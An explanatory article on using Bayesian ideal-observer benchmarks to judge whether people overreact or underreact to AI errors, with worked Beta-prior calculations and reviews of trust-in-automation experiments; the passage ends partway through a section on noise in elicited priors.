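# Ideal-observer benchmarks for judging whether people overreact or underreact to AI errors

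## Why a loss of trust needs a standard of comparison

An ideal-observer benchmark is a calculation of how far a belief should move when new evidence comes in. The ideal observer is a hypothetical reasoner who starts from stated assumptions, has the same evidence as a real person, and updates its belief using Bayes' rule, the theorem that describes how evidence changes the probability of a hypothesis. Researchers then compare the observer's change in belief with the person's. In studies of artificial intelligence (AI), the evidence is usually a series of right and wrong answers from the AI, and the belief is about how often the AI is right.

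Suppose a user believes that an AI assistant answers 90% of her questions correctly, then sees one error and lowers her estimate to 80%. Whether she has overreacted depends on what the 90% was based on. One error gives her little reason to change an estimate based on two years of daily use, but good reason to sharply lower one she took from an advertisement that morning. She could report the same two numbers in either case, so the numbers alone cannot show a bias.

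Comparing her with herself on other occasions doesn't settle the question either. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reports an experiment on AI recommendations in which participants who had just seen what looked to them like an obvious AI mistake revised their estimate on the next task in 10.7% of cases, against 22.0% otherwise. Most of that gap arose because people who rarely revise anything supplied most of the cases that followed an apparent mistake. With controls for participant, round and starting estimate, the difference shrank to 0.7 percentage points, which chance could easily produce, though one of the three measures still showed a small drop. Even a clear drop would show only that errors matter to people, without establishing how much they ought to matter.

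### Trust, reliability belief and reliance

"Trust" covers more than the 90% in this example. Lee and See (2004) define it as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach her goals when she is uncertain and vulnerable. This is the most common definition in the field, and *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* (Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues, 2023) quotes it.

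The 90% is a reliability belief, a person's estimate of the probability that the AI's next answer is correct. Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024), in *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, treat such estimates as an especially important component of trust. In the experiments they analyse, students classified ships with an automated adviser and, after every ship, answered the question "what is the probability that the automation's next classification will be correct?"

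Reliance is what a person does with the output, such as accepting an answer or delegating a task. Trust and reliance usually rise and fall together, but Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues report that the strength of the link varies widely because workload and risk also affect what people do. Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that people may have to use a system they distrust. Disciplines also use the word "trust" differently. *Human Trust in AI* (Irlenbusch, 2026), a survey of experimental economics, uses "trust in AI" to mean reliance under uncertainty. A report of "lost trust" may therefore rest on a questionnaire score, a stated probability or a refused recommendation, and only the stated probability can be compared directly with the output of Bayes' rule.

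### Bayes' rule in odds form

The odds of one hypothesis against another are the ratio of their probabilities. Edwards (1966), in *Nonconservative Probabilistic Information Processing Systems*, a report for the US Air Force, gives the version of the rule that is easiest to use by hand:

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

The prior odds are the odds of the first hypothesis against the second before seeing the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds afterward. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second.

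Suppose the user thinks her assistant is either strong, and right 95% of the time, or weak, and right 60% of the time. Her prior odds are 6 to 1 that it is strong, so her reliability belief is the weighted average, 6/7 × 0.95 + 1/7 × 0.60 = 0.90. Then the assistant makes an error. A strong assistant errs with probability 0.05 and a weak one with probability 0.40, so the likelihood ratio of strong to weak is 1/8. The posterior odds are 6 × 1/8, or 3 to 4, and the new reliability belief is 3/7 × 0.95 + 4/7 × 0.60 = 0.75. The benchmark step, which is the change the ideal observer makes after this one outcome, is 15 points. The user lowers her belief by only 10 points, so she underreacts.

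If she instead thinks the assistant is right either 95% or 85% of the time, with equal probability, her reliability belief is still 90%. The likelihood ratio of an error under 95% versus 85% reliability is 0.05/0.15, or 1/3, so the posterior odds are 1 to 3 and her new belief should be 87.5%. Her ten-point drop is four times the benchmark's 2.5 points.

She began at 90%, saw one error and said 80% both times. The verdict flipped because the range of assistants she thought possible was different. (Studies usually let reliability take any value between 0 and 1, with the Beta-binomial model in place of two hypotheses, but the dependence on the starting belief is the same.)

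### Being right, choosing well and updating correctly

There are three separate questions: whether the user updated correctly, whether her view of the assistant is now accurate, and whether her choices turn out well.

The oldest standard in this literature is calibration, the agreement between a person's belief about an AI's accuracy and its true accuracy. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) traces it to work in the 1980s and 1990s on operators who trusted automated systems too much or too little. To check calibration, a researcher compares the person's estimate with the AI's accuracy and can ignore what evidence the person has seen.

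The payoff standard measures whether a person's decisions earn as much as they could. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) base it on a rational decision-maker who sees both the human's own answer and the AI's and follows whichever has the higher expected payoff. They object to the common definition of appropriate reliance, accepting the AI's advice when it is correct and rejecting it when it isn't, because it doesn't distinguish forming a correct belief about the AI from acting well on that belief.

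A user's trust in an assistant can fall without changing how many answers she gets right. Suppose she must either always answer for herself or always take the assistant's answer, and her estimate of the assistant's accuracy falls from 90% to 80%. If she would be right 70% of the time alone, she follows the assistant at either estimate, so the fall doesn't affect her results, whatever the assistant's true accuracy. If she would be right 85% of the time alone, the same fall makes her stop following it, and if its true accuracy is 90%, she gets five fewer answers right in every hundred.

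Whether someone updates correctly depends only on whether her belief moves as far as the evidence warrants, so even a perfect updater can end up badly calibrated. The user in the earlier example gives odds of 6 to 1 that her assistant is strong (95% reliable) rather than weak (60%). Suppose it is strong, but two of its first five answers happen to be wrong. A little over 2% of people with a strong assistant will have a start at least that bad. Each error multiplies the odds by 1/8 and each correct answer by 0.95/0.60, about 1.58, so the posterior odds are roughly 0.37 to 1 and the ideal observer's reliability belief is 69%. That is about 25 points below the truth, even though the observer has made no mistake. A user who ignored all five answers and stayed at 90% would be only five points off, and so far better calibrated, despite having learned nothing from them.

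The two standards are connected, but only across many cases. If strong assistants are six times as common as weak ones, then among all the occasions on which this observer estimates 69%, the next answer is right 69% of the time. An unlucky run can still leave a user's estimate below the true accuracy of their particular assistant. So if participants in an experiment finish with estimates below the AI's true accuracy, that alone doesn't show that they overreacted. They may have had bad luck, or may have started too low and barely changed their estimates.

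### A norm or a description

Papers in this literature use Bayes' rule either as a norm or as a description, and they don't always make clear which. To use it as a norm, a researcher sets the ideal observer's assumptions on grounds independent of the revisions being judged, then measures how far people depart from the result. To use it as a description, the researcher fits some of the model's parameters to people's answers. A good fit then shows how people revise, but not that they revise as they should.

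Strickland and colleagues fitted seven learning models to the reliability judgements of 240 students. These included one Bayesian model and the "delta rule", which moves the estimate a fixed share of the way towards the latest outcome. An earlier Bayesian model by Wang and colleagues had described some people well but failed for others, whose judgements shifted faster than it allowed. Those people were not necessarily overreacting, because the model gives old and recent outcomes equal weight, and in the ship experiments the adviser's reliability often jumped without warning. Someone who discounts old outcomes in such a setting may judge reliability better than the model does.

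The same caution applies to *Learning to Trust* (2026), which fitted separate learning rates for right and wrong answers. With an overconfident AI, baseline trust had a learning rate of 0.46 after errors and 0.29 after correct answers. The paper interprets this as people learning most from the most informative outcomes, and the direction of the difference fits that interpretation. Judging whether 0.46 is too high requires a calculation that doesn't take its numbers from the participants. A model described as Bayesian doesn't necessarily provide a standard for accuracy either. *The Bayesian Sampler* models people as judging probabilities from a limited number of mental samples, and its predicted estimates are pulled away from 0 and 1, so a person could match the model perfectly and still misstate the probabilities.

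### From poker chips to AI assistants

The method of comparing how people revise their beliefs with how Bayes' rule would revise them comes from psychology laboratories of the early 1960s, especially that of Ward Edwards and his colleagues at the University of Michigan. *On the Generalizability of Experimental Results* (Winkler and Murphy, 1973) describes their standard task. The experimenter has two bags of poker chips, for example one with 70 red and 30 blue and the other with 30 red and 70 blue. He picks a bag at random and draws chips from it one at a time, putting each one back, and the subject says how probable it is that he picked each bag. The setup gives the ideal observer all the information it needs, since the prior odds are 1 to 1 and each red chip has a likelihood ratio of 7/3 in favor of the mostly red bag.

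Phillips and Edwards (1966), in *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task*, found that subjects usually revised their probabilities less than Bayes' theorem prescribes, which Edwards called conservatism. Edwards (2013), in *Conservatism in human information processing*, a reissue of a 1968 essay, estimated that people need two to five observations to revise as much as the theorem prescribes after one. After two red chips, the ideal observer is 84% sure of the mostly red bag, while a subject who needs two chips to revise as much as the observer does after one is 70% sure. He thought this was mainly because people judge each item of evidence well but combine the items badly. In his Air Force report, he therefore proposed a warning system in which experts estimate the likelihood ratio of each incoming report and a computer multiplies the ratios.

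People did not always revise too little. Phillips and Edwards found that conservatism shrank as each chip became less informative, and Winkler and Murphy cite work in which people given weak evidence revised too much. Winkler and Murphy also questioned the standard, because outside the laboratory items of evidence often repeat one another, conditions change, and sources make mistakes. A subject who expects the same of the bags will revise less than the experimenter's formula requires, and will look biased because the formula rests on different assumptions.

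Corner, Harris and Hahn (2010), in *Conservatism in Belief Revision and Participant Skepticism*, explored the possibility that subjects may doubt that the draws are random. They had reason to, since the experimenter in the classic experiments could often choose the colour by touch. If a subject thinks that the chip shown matches a genuine random draw only four times in five, the likelihood ratio of a red chip falls from 2.33 to 0.62/0.38, or 1.63, and a cautious revision is correct. Nobody had measured the subjects' doubts, so this doesn't prove that they were good Bayesians, but it shows that judging them "conservative" depended on the experimenter's assumptions as well as their behaviour.

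Research on Bayesian reasoning later moved towards textbook problems with a single answer, and *The psychology of Bayesian reasoning* recommends a return to designs that collect an estimate before and after each new piece of evidence. Automation researchers mostly worked separately, and they measured calibration or fitted equations to changes in trust over time, as Lee and Moray did for people running a simulated orange juice pasteurisation plant.

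Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, bring the two lines together. They had 240 participants work with a scripted AI on grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images. They recorded beliefs about the AI's accuracy separately from decisions to delegate, and named Bayes' rule as the norm. Beliefs moved in the right direction at about half the Bayesian rate, which is the conservatism Edwards described. This needn't conflict with "algorithm aversion", the tendency to avoid algorithms after seeing them err, which Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey documented in 2015, because conservatism concerns beliefs and algorithm aversion concerns choices. The old objection also applies to the figure of one half, which comes from comparing participants with an observer who treats the AI's accuracy within a task as constant. It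 was constant in the experiment, but participants may not have assumed so.

### Four choices behind every benchmark

Winkler and Murphy's doubts about poker-chip experiments apply to AI errors with few changes. Anyone who builds an ideal observer for AI errors has to make four choices, and each can change the verdict on the user who went from 90% to 80%.

1. The starting belief. The figure of 90% is not enough, because the observer also needs to know how firmly the user held it. In the two calculations above, this choice alone moved the benchmark step from 15 points to 2.5.
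2. Whether reliability can change. If the provider may have replaced the model last night, a long record of correct answers counts for less and a fresh error for more. Winkler and Murphy expected the possibility of change to make people revise less; for a user with a long good record it can justify revising more.
3. What an error reveals. A slip on an obscure question and a slip in simple addition are both one error, but they need not have the same likelihood ratio. People do treat them differently: Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues cite evidence that operators lose more trust when automation fails at an easy task.
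4. What evidence the person saw. An experimenter's log may hold a hundred answers of which the user checked six, and she may have picked those six because they looked wrong. The observer has to work from her six and take account of how she came to check them.

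## Calculating how far one error should move belief

The static observer is the simplest ideal observer that spreads its starting belief over every reliability between 0 and 1, instead of over just two possible values. It assumes that the AI's reliability never changes.

### A belief as a count of imagined answers

The usual way to describe such a starting belief is the Beta distribution. It works like a tally of answers that the user imagines she has already seen, of which *a* were correct and *b* were wrong. The probability density at each possible reliability *r* is proportional to

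r^(a − 1) × (1 − r)^(b − 1)

The mean of this distribution, a/(a + b), is the user's reliability belief, *m*. The total, a + b, is the prior strength, *n0*, which expresses how firmly she holds that belief. A user with m = 0.90 and n0 = 8 has a = 7.2 imagined correct answers and b = 0.8 imagined wrong ones. These counts needn't be whole numbers or come from real answers she has seen.

With this distribution, applying Bayes' rule amounts to adding one to a count. An assistant with reliability *r* answers correctly with probability *r*, so a correct answer multiplies the density at each *r* by *r*, which raises *a* by one. An error multiplies it by (1 − r), which raises *b* by one. The new mean is therefore (m × n0 + 1)/(n0 + 1) after a correct answer and (m × n0)/(n0 + 1) after an error. If *f* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an error, one formula covers both:

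new mean = m + (f − m)/(n0 + 1)

The benchmark step is the gap between what happened and what the user expected, divided by the new size of the tally. Each outcome adds one to the tally, so the divisor for the *t*-th outcome is n0 + t. Biswas and colleagues used this rule as their benchmark for ten answers in each of their three tasks.

The table applies the formula to the user who believed 90%, saw one error and said 80%.

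| Prior strength (n0) | Imagined answers, right and wrong | Belief after one error | Benchmark step | Her ten-point fall is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 and 0.2 | 60% | 30 points | an underreaction |
| 8 | 7.2 and 0.8 | 80% | 10 points | exactly right |
| 100 | 90 and 10 | 89.1% | 0.9 points | an overreaction |

The 30-point fall after one error follows from a prior strength of 2. This user thinks there is about a 46% chance that the assistant is right more than 99% of the time, and she spreads the rest of her probability over lower accuracies, some of them much lower. One error nearly rules out an accuracy above 99%. The user with a prior strength of 100 puts almost all her probability on accuracies between 80% and 97%. Any assistant in that range makes occasional errors, so one error changes her estimate very little.

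The same logic applies to the two-assistant examples. One error lowers the mean of any starting belief by V/(1 − m), where *m* is the mean and *V* is the variance, so at a given *m* the size of the first drop depends only on the variance. The user who thought her assistant was either 95% or 60% reliable should respond to a first error as someone with a prior strength of 5 would. The user who thought hers was either 95% or 85% reliable should respond as someone with a prior strength of 35 would.

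### Why an error should move belief further than a success

At m = 0.90 and n0 = 8, an error lowers belief by 10 points and a correct answer raises it by only 1.1. The divisor is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the gap between outcome and expectation, which is 0.90 for an error and 0.10 for a success. In general, an error moves belief m/(1 − m) times as far as a success. The two move belief equally at 50%, and the ratio rises to 2.3 to 1 at 70%, 4 to 1 at 80% and 9 to 1 at 90%. Below 50% the asymmetry reverses, so someone who thinks an AI is right only 30% of the time should move 2.3 times as far after a correct answer as after an error.

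This asymmetry doesn't depend on the Beta distribution. Before the next answer arrives, the user expects her belief to rise a little with probability *m* and fall a lot with probability 1 − *m*. These changes must average to zero, because if she expected her belief to fall on average, she should have lowered it already. So *m* times the rise must equal (1 − *m*) times the fall, which gives the same ratio whatever the shape of her starting belief.

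An observer who starts at 90% and sees one error therefore needs nine correct answers to get back to 90%, whatever the prior strength. So trust is hard to build and easy to lose even for a perfect Bayesian who thinks well of an AI, though people often treat this as a fact about human psychology.

### How much of the observed asymmetry the rule explains

*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) traces this pattern to Lee and Moray's 1992 pasteurisation experiment, in which operators rated their trust after every trial and a pump failed on trials 26 and 40. Trust rose mildly while the pump worked and fell sharply after each fault. Trust also fell sharply in a 2012 experiment by Manzey and colleagues, which had one or two failures among 20 successes.

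If someone's trust ends where it started after 48 successes and two failures, the average failure must have lowered it 24 times as much as the average success raised it, whether or not the person is biased. When failures are this rare, much of the asymmetry between the effects of failures and successes follows from arithmetic.

Yang and colleagues tested whether the asymmetry persists when failures are common. They showed 75 adults 150 pictures, then gave them 40 trials in which they had to pick which of two pictures they had seen before. Participants first chose alone, then saw an automated aid's recommendation and made a final choice. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group, and participants knew only that it was imperfect. They learned whether their final choice was right, and since there were only two pictures, they could work out whether the aid had been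 right too. Then they rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100.

The fairest comparisons hold the participant's own performance fixed. When participants chose correctly both times, a wrong recommendation lowered trust by 3.7 points on average and a correct one raised it by 1.2, a ratio of 3.1 to 1. When they chose wrongly both times, the average drop was 4.2 points and the average rise was 1.6, a ratio of 2.6 to 1. Both differences were far too large to attribute to chance.

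The paper treats the stronger effect of failures as a finding about how people adjust trust, but doesn't compare it with the asymmetry that Bayes' rule produces. A rough comparison can use average trust after the last trial, which was 56.6, 73.8 and 81.6 in the three groups, or about 71 overall. If a trust rating of 71 stands for a reliability belief of 71%, then under Bayes' rule a failure should move belief 2.4 times as much as a success. The rule therefore accounts for most of the observed asymmetry, and failures carry only about 1.1 to 1.3 times the weight, relative to successes, that it gives them.

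There are reasons to be cautious about this. A trust rating isn't a probability, and trust at the end of the session may differ from trust along the way. The rule also predicts that the asymmetry grows with trust, from 1.3:1 in the least trusting group to 4.4:1 in the most trusting, but Yang and colleagues found no significant effect of the aid's reliability on any of these comparisons. This counts somewhat against the rule, though they chose their sample size to detect large effects and could have missed a moderate one.

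The ratio also doesn't show whether the steps were too large. An observer with a prior strength of 3, whose belief stayed near 70%, would lose about 4.1 points per error and gain 1.7 per success, averaged over the trials that Yang and colleagues analysed. Participants' beliefs changed by close to these amounts. An observer with a prior strength of 20 would lose only 1.9 points and gain 0.8, and by that standard participants overreacted to both errors and successes. Nobody measured how firmly participants held their starting beliefs, so the data can't show which observer is the right benchmark.

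### What an excess would look like

A person can overreact to errors in two ways. The fall after an error may be too large compared with the rise after a success, or too large in itself. Lee and Moray's experiment shows why these need separate checks. Suppose an operator starts at 90% with a prior strength of 8 and then sees 25 trials without a fault. The static observer's belief is now 97.6%, and at that level a fault should move it 40 times as far as a success. But the fault should still lower belief by only 2.9 points out of 100, because the operator has so much experience with the pump. Almost no observed ratio would therefore be too large, but a drop of even one point on Lee and Moray's ten-point scale would be far too large, at least for an operator who is sure that the pump can't have deteriorated.

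Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, built a model that can represent the first kind of excess directly. It keeps the Beta distribution, but the weight a success adds to the success tally can differ from the weight a failure adds to the failure tally. For the ideal observer, the two weights are equal. Guo and Yang fitted the model to the trust ratings of 39 people who each completed 100 trials with four simulated surveillance drones, and the failure weight was generally larger. Because the model already contains the ratio m/(1 − m), a larger failure weight is asymmetry beyond what the rule produces.

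Unequal weights also have a lasting effect. With equal weights, belief eventually settles at the AI's true reliability. Guo and Yang illustrate their model with weights of 20 for successes and 50 for failures, which make trust in an AI that is right 90% of the time settle at 78%. In Yang and colleagues' study, all three groups finished 6 to 13 points below the true reliability. Extra weight on failures could explain this gap, but so could a habit of giving trust ratings somewhat below one's estimate of the AI's accuracy. The same habit could also have inflated Guo and Yang's failure weights.

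Stated probabilities avoid this problem. In *The Belief Update Gate*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) reanalysed data from their earlier experiment to find what predicts whether a person changes her stated belief at all after seeing the AI's answer. The best predictor was the gap between outcome and prior belief, which is the numerator of the one-step rule. With that gap held constant, the odds of a change were still about 12% lower after a correct answer than after an error, so errors had slightly more effect than the rule accounts for. They caution that this might reflect sensitivity to failures, but it might also arise because people use the response scale coarsely or because those who already report very high beliefs have little room to go higher.

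Yang and colleagues also report differences that the rule alone doesn't produce. Trust fell by 5.0 points when participants abandoned a correct answer to follow a wrong recommendation, and by 3.7 when they kept their correct answer. The paper calls this outcome bias, since the aid made the same kind of mistake both times and only the consequences differed. For the static observer, both are simply errors. However, trust may have started higher when participants followed the aid, because people are more likely to follow an aid they trust more, and the rule's step after an error is proportional to *m*. To explain the whole difference, trust would have had to be about a third higher on those trials, which seems a lot for the same person within one session, so some outcome bias probably remains.

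### What the static observer takes for granted

All these numbers rest on four assumptions about the AI and the evidence.

The static observer assumes that outcomes are independent, meaning that once the AI's reliability is fixed, an error on one question doesn't make an error on the next more likely. If a user asks two versions of the same question and the assistant gets both wrong for the same reason, she learns little more from the second error. With a prior strength of 8, the static observer's estimate of the AI's reliability starts at 90% and falls to 80% after the first error and 72% after the second. If the second error was bound to follow from the first, the user should stay at 80%, and an analyst who used the static observer would wrongly conclude that she had ignored the second error.

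Reliability is constant. Guo and Yang list this as a limitation of their own model, because a robot may learn and improve.

The calculation gives every error the same weight, and every correct answer the same weight. This is a problem even in Yang and colleagues' simple task, where a correct recommendation raised trust by 1.9 points when participants had first chosen wrongly and by 1.2 when they had first chosen correctly. They describe this as a contrast effect, a bias in which a comparison influences a judgement. But an aid that succeeds where the participant failed may also have shown that it can handle a hard pair of pictures, which is better evidence of skill than success on an easy pair.

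Finally, the calculation assumes that the user sees every outcome and has no doubt about it. Biswas and colleagues ensured this by showing the correct answer after every trial, but someone using an assistant at work often has to decide for herself whether an answer was wrong.

### Order should not matter, and steps should shrink

Researchers can test two predictions of the static observer without knowing a person's prior strength. First, the order of outcomes does not affect the final belief, because the observer counts only how many answers were right and how many were wrong. Second, the same outcome moves belief less from the same starting level as experience grows.

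Suppose a user starts at 90% with a prior strength of 8 and sees ten answers, two of them wrong. If the errors come first, her belief should fall to 72% and then climb to 84.4%. If they come last, it should climb to 95% and then fall to 84.4%. The two errors lower her belief by 18 points in the first case and by fewer than 11 in the second. A researcher who looked only at the size of these falls might wrongly conclude that early errors do more lasting damage, although their order doesn't change this observer's final belief.

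An experimenter can test the first prediction by showing everyone the same number of errors in a random order and comparing their final estimates. People often give the latest outcomes extra weight, which contradicts the prediction but can be sensible if the AI may have changed.

Lee and Moray's model of trust contradicts both predictions. As Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues describe it, trust on each trial is the sum of a fixed share of trust on the previous trial, fixed multiples of the system's performance and of any fault on the current and previous trials, and random noise. A fault on trial 40 therefore has the same direct effect as one on trial 26. By contrast, the first fault in the pasteurisation example lowers the static observer's belief by 2.9 points and the second by 2.0. The effect of a fault in Lee and Moray's model also fades from trial to trial, so a late fault lowers final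 trust more than an early one.

Lee and Moray's model uses nothing earlier than the previous trial. Raeth and Reising (1998), in *Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*, report Moray's explanation that including earlier trials didn't improve the fit. Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, found that the effects of a fault were spread over several trials. This is compatible with the model because a fault lowers trust immediately, and lower trust carries over to the next trial. A Bayesian observer can also have a short memory. The static observer needs only its previous belief, the latest outcome and a count of earlier outcomes. Lee and Moray's equation leaves out the count, so its steps can't shrink as outcomes accumulate.

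The evidence that real people's steps shrink with experience is fairly good. Guo and Yang compared their model with an adapted version of Lee and Moray's on the same 39 people. Guo and Yang's model had a typical prediction error of 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.101 for the older model. They credit part of the improvement to shrinking steps, since most participants' trust fluctuated early on and then settled. But the models also differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of experience.

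*Clustering Human Trust Dynamics for Customized Real-time Prediction* (2021) reports a related pattern in people who rated their trust in an automated driving system at each intersection. Their trust dropped drastically once they saw that the system was imperfect, and then usually rose less than it had at first, which the paper attributes to their having realised the system could fail. The static observer also recovers more slowly after an error. Starting at 50% with a prior strength of 2, its belief climbs to 67%, 75% and 80% after three successes, and one error returns it to 67%. The next success adds 4.8 points, compared with 8.3 the first time belief stood at 67%, because the observer now has more evidence and each new success counts for less.

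In Biswas and colleagues' data, people changed their stated belief after 36% to 37% of the first three answers in each task, and after roughly 29% to 33% of later ones. Belief changes that get smaller over the task would produce this decline if people don't report very small ones. The decline could also come from boredom with answering the same question ten times in a row. Biswas and colleagues also warn that a trial's position is confounded with the feedback people had received and the beliefs they had reached by then.

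## Measuring the starting belief and the size of the update

To set up the static observer, researchers need two numbers from each person: their reliability belief *m* and their prior strength *n0*. Researchers can get *m* by asking how likely the AI is to be right next time. Prior strength is much harder to measure, because few people have considered how many imagined answers would carry the same weight as their belief.

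### Asking for the prior, supplying it, or fitting it

The most direct approach is to ask a person how many observed answers her 80% estimate should count as, such as five or fifty. This assumes that she knows how firmly she holds the belief and can express that as a count. Even medical investigators can seldom specify such quantities precisely, according to *Elicitation of a beta prior for bayesian inference in clinical trials*. In *Prior Knowledge Elicitation*, Mikkola, Martin and colleagues (2024) judge that usable tools for eliciting prior beliefs are still fairly far off.

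If a study recorded only a trust rating from 1 to 5, even *m* is missing. Suppose a participant's rating falls from 4 to 3 after an error, and her prior strength is 4. If the ratings are evenly spaced from 0% to 100%, her estimate fell 25 points, from 75% to 50%. The observer's estimate would have fallen 15 points, so she overreacted. But if she gives a 1 to an AI that does no better than a coin toss, and the ratings are evenly spaced from 50% to 100%, her estimate fell 12.5 points, from 87.5% to 75%. The observer's estimate would have fallen 17.5 points, so she underreacted. The ratings alone don't show which conversion is right, and they may not be evenly spaced. A study that collects both ratings and probabilities could estimate the conversion, but it would still have to assume that the conversion stays the same after an error.

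Researchers can also supply the prior, as the poker-chip experimenters did when they told subjects what was in the bags. *Belief updating*, a study of financial decisions with assigned starting beliefs, found that people updated close to Bayes' rule on average and gave good news no more weight than bad. In a study of AI errors, researchers can state the AI's track record, such as 18 right answers out of the last 20. If a participant thought every level of reliability was equally likely before seeing that record, her belief should now carry the weight of 19 right answers and 3 wrong ones. Her expected accuracy, *m*, is then 86%, the weight of her belief, *n0*, is 22 answers, and one error should lower *m* by 3.8 percentage points.

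This assumes she believes the record and thinks it applies to the questions ahead. If she suspects the experimenter chose a flattering sample and gives each answer half weight, her *n0* is only 12 and the error should lower her estimate by 6.4 points. The experimenter also has to state the number of answers, because "This AI is 90% accurate" is compatible with any *n0*.

Finally, a researcher can leave *n0* unmeasured and choose the value that best reproduces the person's later answers. This is useful for prediction, but it assumes that she weighs evidence correctly, which is what the benchmark is supposed to test. An equation that Biswas and colleagues use in their reanalysis shows the problem. It gives each outcome a weight λ, where 1 is correct and anything lower is underweighting. After *t* answers, *S* of them right, belief is

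(m × n0 + λ × S) / (n0 + λ × t)

Dividing the top and bottom by λ leaves only the ratio n0/λ. A person with a prior strength of 4 who gives evidence half its proper weight therefore reports the same beliefs as a perfect updater with a prior strength of 8. The researcher can't distinguish the two with any amount of later data, and so needs a measure of *n0* that doesn't come from the updates under test.

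### Two hypothetical answers

Biswas and colleagues obtained their measure from "what if" questions. Before each task, participants said how likely the AI was to answer correctly. They then said what they would believe about its following answer if this one were correct, and if it were incorrect. The idea goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who called it the device of imaginary results. *A Comparison of Two Elicitation Methods for a Prior Distribution* applied it to Beta priors and found in simulations that it seemed less sensitive to mistakes in people's answers than an existing method.

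Call the two hypothetical beliefs *b+* (after a correct answer) and *b−* (after an error). By the one-step rule, both are fractions with n0 + 1 at the bottom, and the top is m × n0 + 1 for *b+* and m × n0 for *b−*. Subtracting one from the other removes *m*:

b+ − b− = 1/(n0 + 1)

A wide gap between a user's forecasts after a success and after an error means that she holds her starting belief weakly. Suppose she says 80% now, 84% after a success and 64% after an error. The gap is 0.20, which equals 1/(n0 + 1), so her prior strength, n0, is 4. Her starting belief is equivalent to having seen 3.2 right answers and 0.8 wrong ones. Adding one to the right or wrong count gives her 84% or 64% forecast, respectively.

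The method collects three numbers but needs only two to determine a Beta prior, so the third can be used to check whether the user's answers are consistent with one. Suppose a user's estimate of the AI's accuracy starts at 80% and would become 82% after one correct answer or 50% after one error. The two-point rise implies a prior strength of 9, while the 30-point fall implies 1.7, so no Beta prior fits all three answers.

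No other starting belief does either, so long as she thinks the AI's reliability is fixed. Her expected changes should average to zero, but with an 80% chance of a success her two forecasts average 0.8 × 82 + 0.2 × 50 = 75.6%. (She could be consistent if she expected the AI to get worse between one answer and the next.)

When the three answers pass this check, with *b+* above *b−*, exactly one Beta prior fits them. But the answers determine only the first update. The user from the first section, who thought her assistant was either 95% or 60% reliable, would give answers that imply a prior strength of 5. If the assistant then got three of ten answers right, an observer with that Beta prior would end at 50%. She should never go below 60%, because she thinks no assistant is worse than that. A researcher using the Beta benchmark would therefore say she had moved only three quarters as far as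 she should.

### When people foresee their own overreaction

If researchers take the prior from a person's own forecast, they can test whether she reacts as she expected to, but not whether the reaction she expected was reasonable.

A user who has relied on an assistant every day for two years might believe it is right 90% of the time. She knows that errors upset her, and forecasts that her belief would drop to 60% after one error and rise to 93.3% after a success. These forecasts are consistent with each other and imply a prior strength of 2. When the assistant makes an error, she reports 60%, which matches the benchmark exactly. Yet after she has seen several hundred answers, one error should lower her belief by less than one percentage point. The benchmark misses her overreaction because it is calculated from forecasts that already include it.

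An overreaction to errors alone, as in the 80, 82 and 50 example, makes a person's answers inconsistent. Biswas and colleagues treat answers as faulty if they are out of range, in the wrong order or degenerate, but 80, 82 and 50 have none of these faults. If the researcher accepts them and uses the gap, *n0* is 2.1 and the benchmark fall is 26 points, so most of the person's 30-point fall looks justified. If the researcher rejects them, the sample excludes someone who expects to overreact.

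People may also respond differently to imagined and real evidence. *Contingent Belief Updating* (Aina, Amelio and Brütt, 2023) explains that the two should have the same effect on a Bayesian. A later version (Aina, Amelio and Brütt, 2024) reports that people treat hypothetical signals as less informative than real ones. If that holds for AI errors, the gap between the two forecasts is too narrow, which makes the estimate of *n0* too high and the benchmark steps too small. People would then seem to react more strongly than they do.

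### An experiment with three tasks

The preregistered experiment by Biswas and colleagues is the fullest comparison of people with a static observer. They recruited US adults online and kept 240 after excluding people who failed comprehension checks or broke the rules. Each participant did ten trials of each of three tasks, in an order that varied between participants, with what looked like a single AI assistant. A script set the assistant's accuracy at 30% for finding grammar errors, 60% for planning a one-day trip and 90% for answering questions about images, and placed the errors at random within each task.

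On each trial, participants chose whether to answer for themselves or let the AI answer. Whichever they chose, they then saw the AI's answer and the correct answer, and said how likely the AI was to be right next time.

For each trial, the analysis compares the change in a participant's stated belief with the benchmark step. It first subtracts the participant's average for that task from both numbers, then fits

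observed change − its average = slope × (benchmark step − its average) + error

This is called the updating slope. A value of 1 matches the ideal observer, and a value below 1 indicates underreaction. Subtracting the averages removes any steady drift, such as a participant growing tired of the AI regardless of what it does.

The paper gives results under several rules for handling faulty "what if" answers. The strict and lenient rules use only priors derived from participants' answers and differ in how much inconsistency they allow. The hybrid rules give many of the remaining cases a fixed prior strength of 5, 10 or 20.

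| Rule for the prior | Participant-task blocks used, out of 720 | Updating slope |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 343 | 0.52 |
| Lenient | 567 | 0.47 |
| Hybrid, fixed value 5 | 656 | 0.47 |
| Hybrid, fixed value 10 | 656 | 0.49 |
| Hybrid, fixed value 20 | 656 | 0.49 |

The standard errors are between 0.04 and 0.06, so chance can't explain the slopes' distance from 1. Biswas and colleagues conclude from these slopes that participants updated conservatively. Since the priors come mostly from participants' own forecasts, the slopes also mean that people reacted about half as much as their forecasts implied. This is the opposite of what we would expect from Aina and colleagues' finding. Perhaps being asked to imagine an error prompts people to name a different number, whereas after a real error they can leave the slider where it is.

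### Noise in the prior

More than half of the blocks failed the strict rule, which suggests that many people found the "what if" questions confusing. Some of the answers that passed are probably inaccurate too, and this lowers the slope even if people update perfectly.

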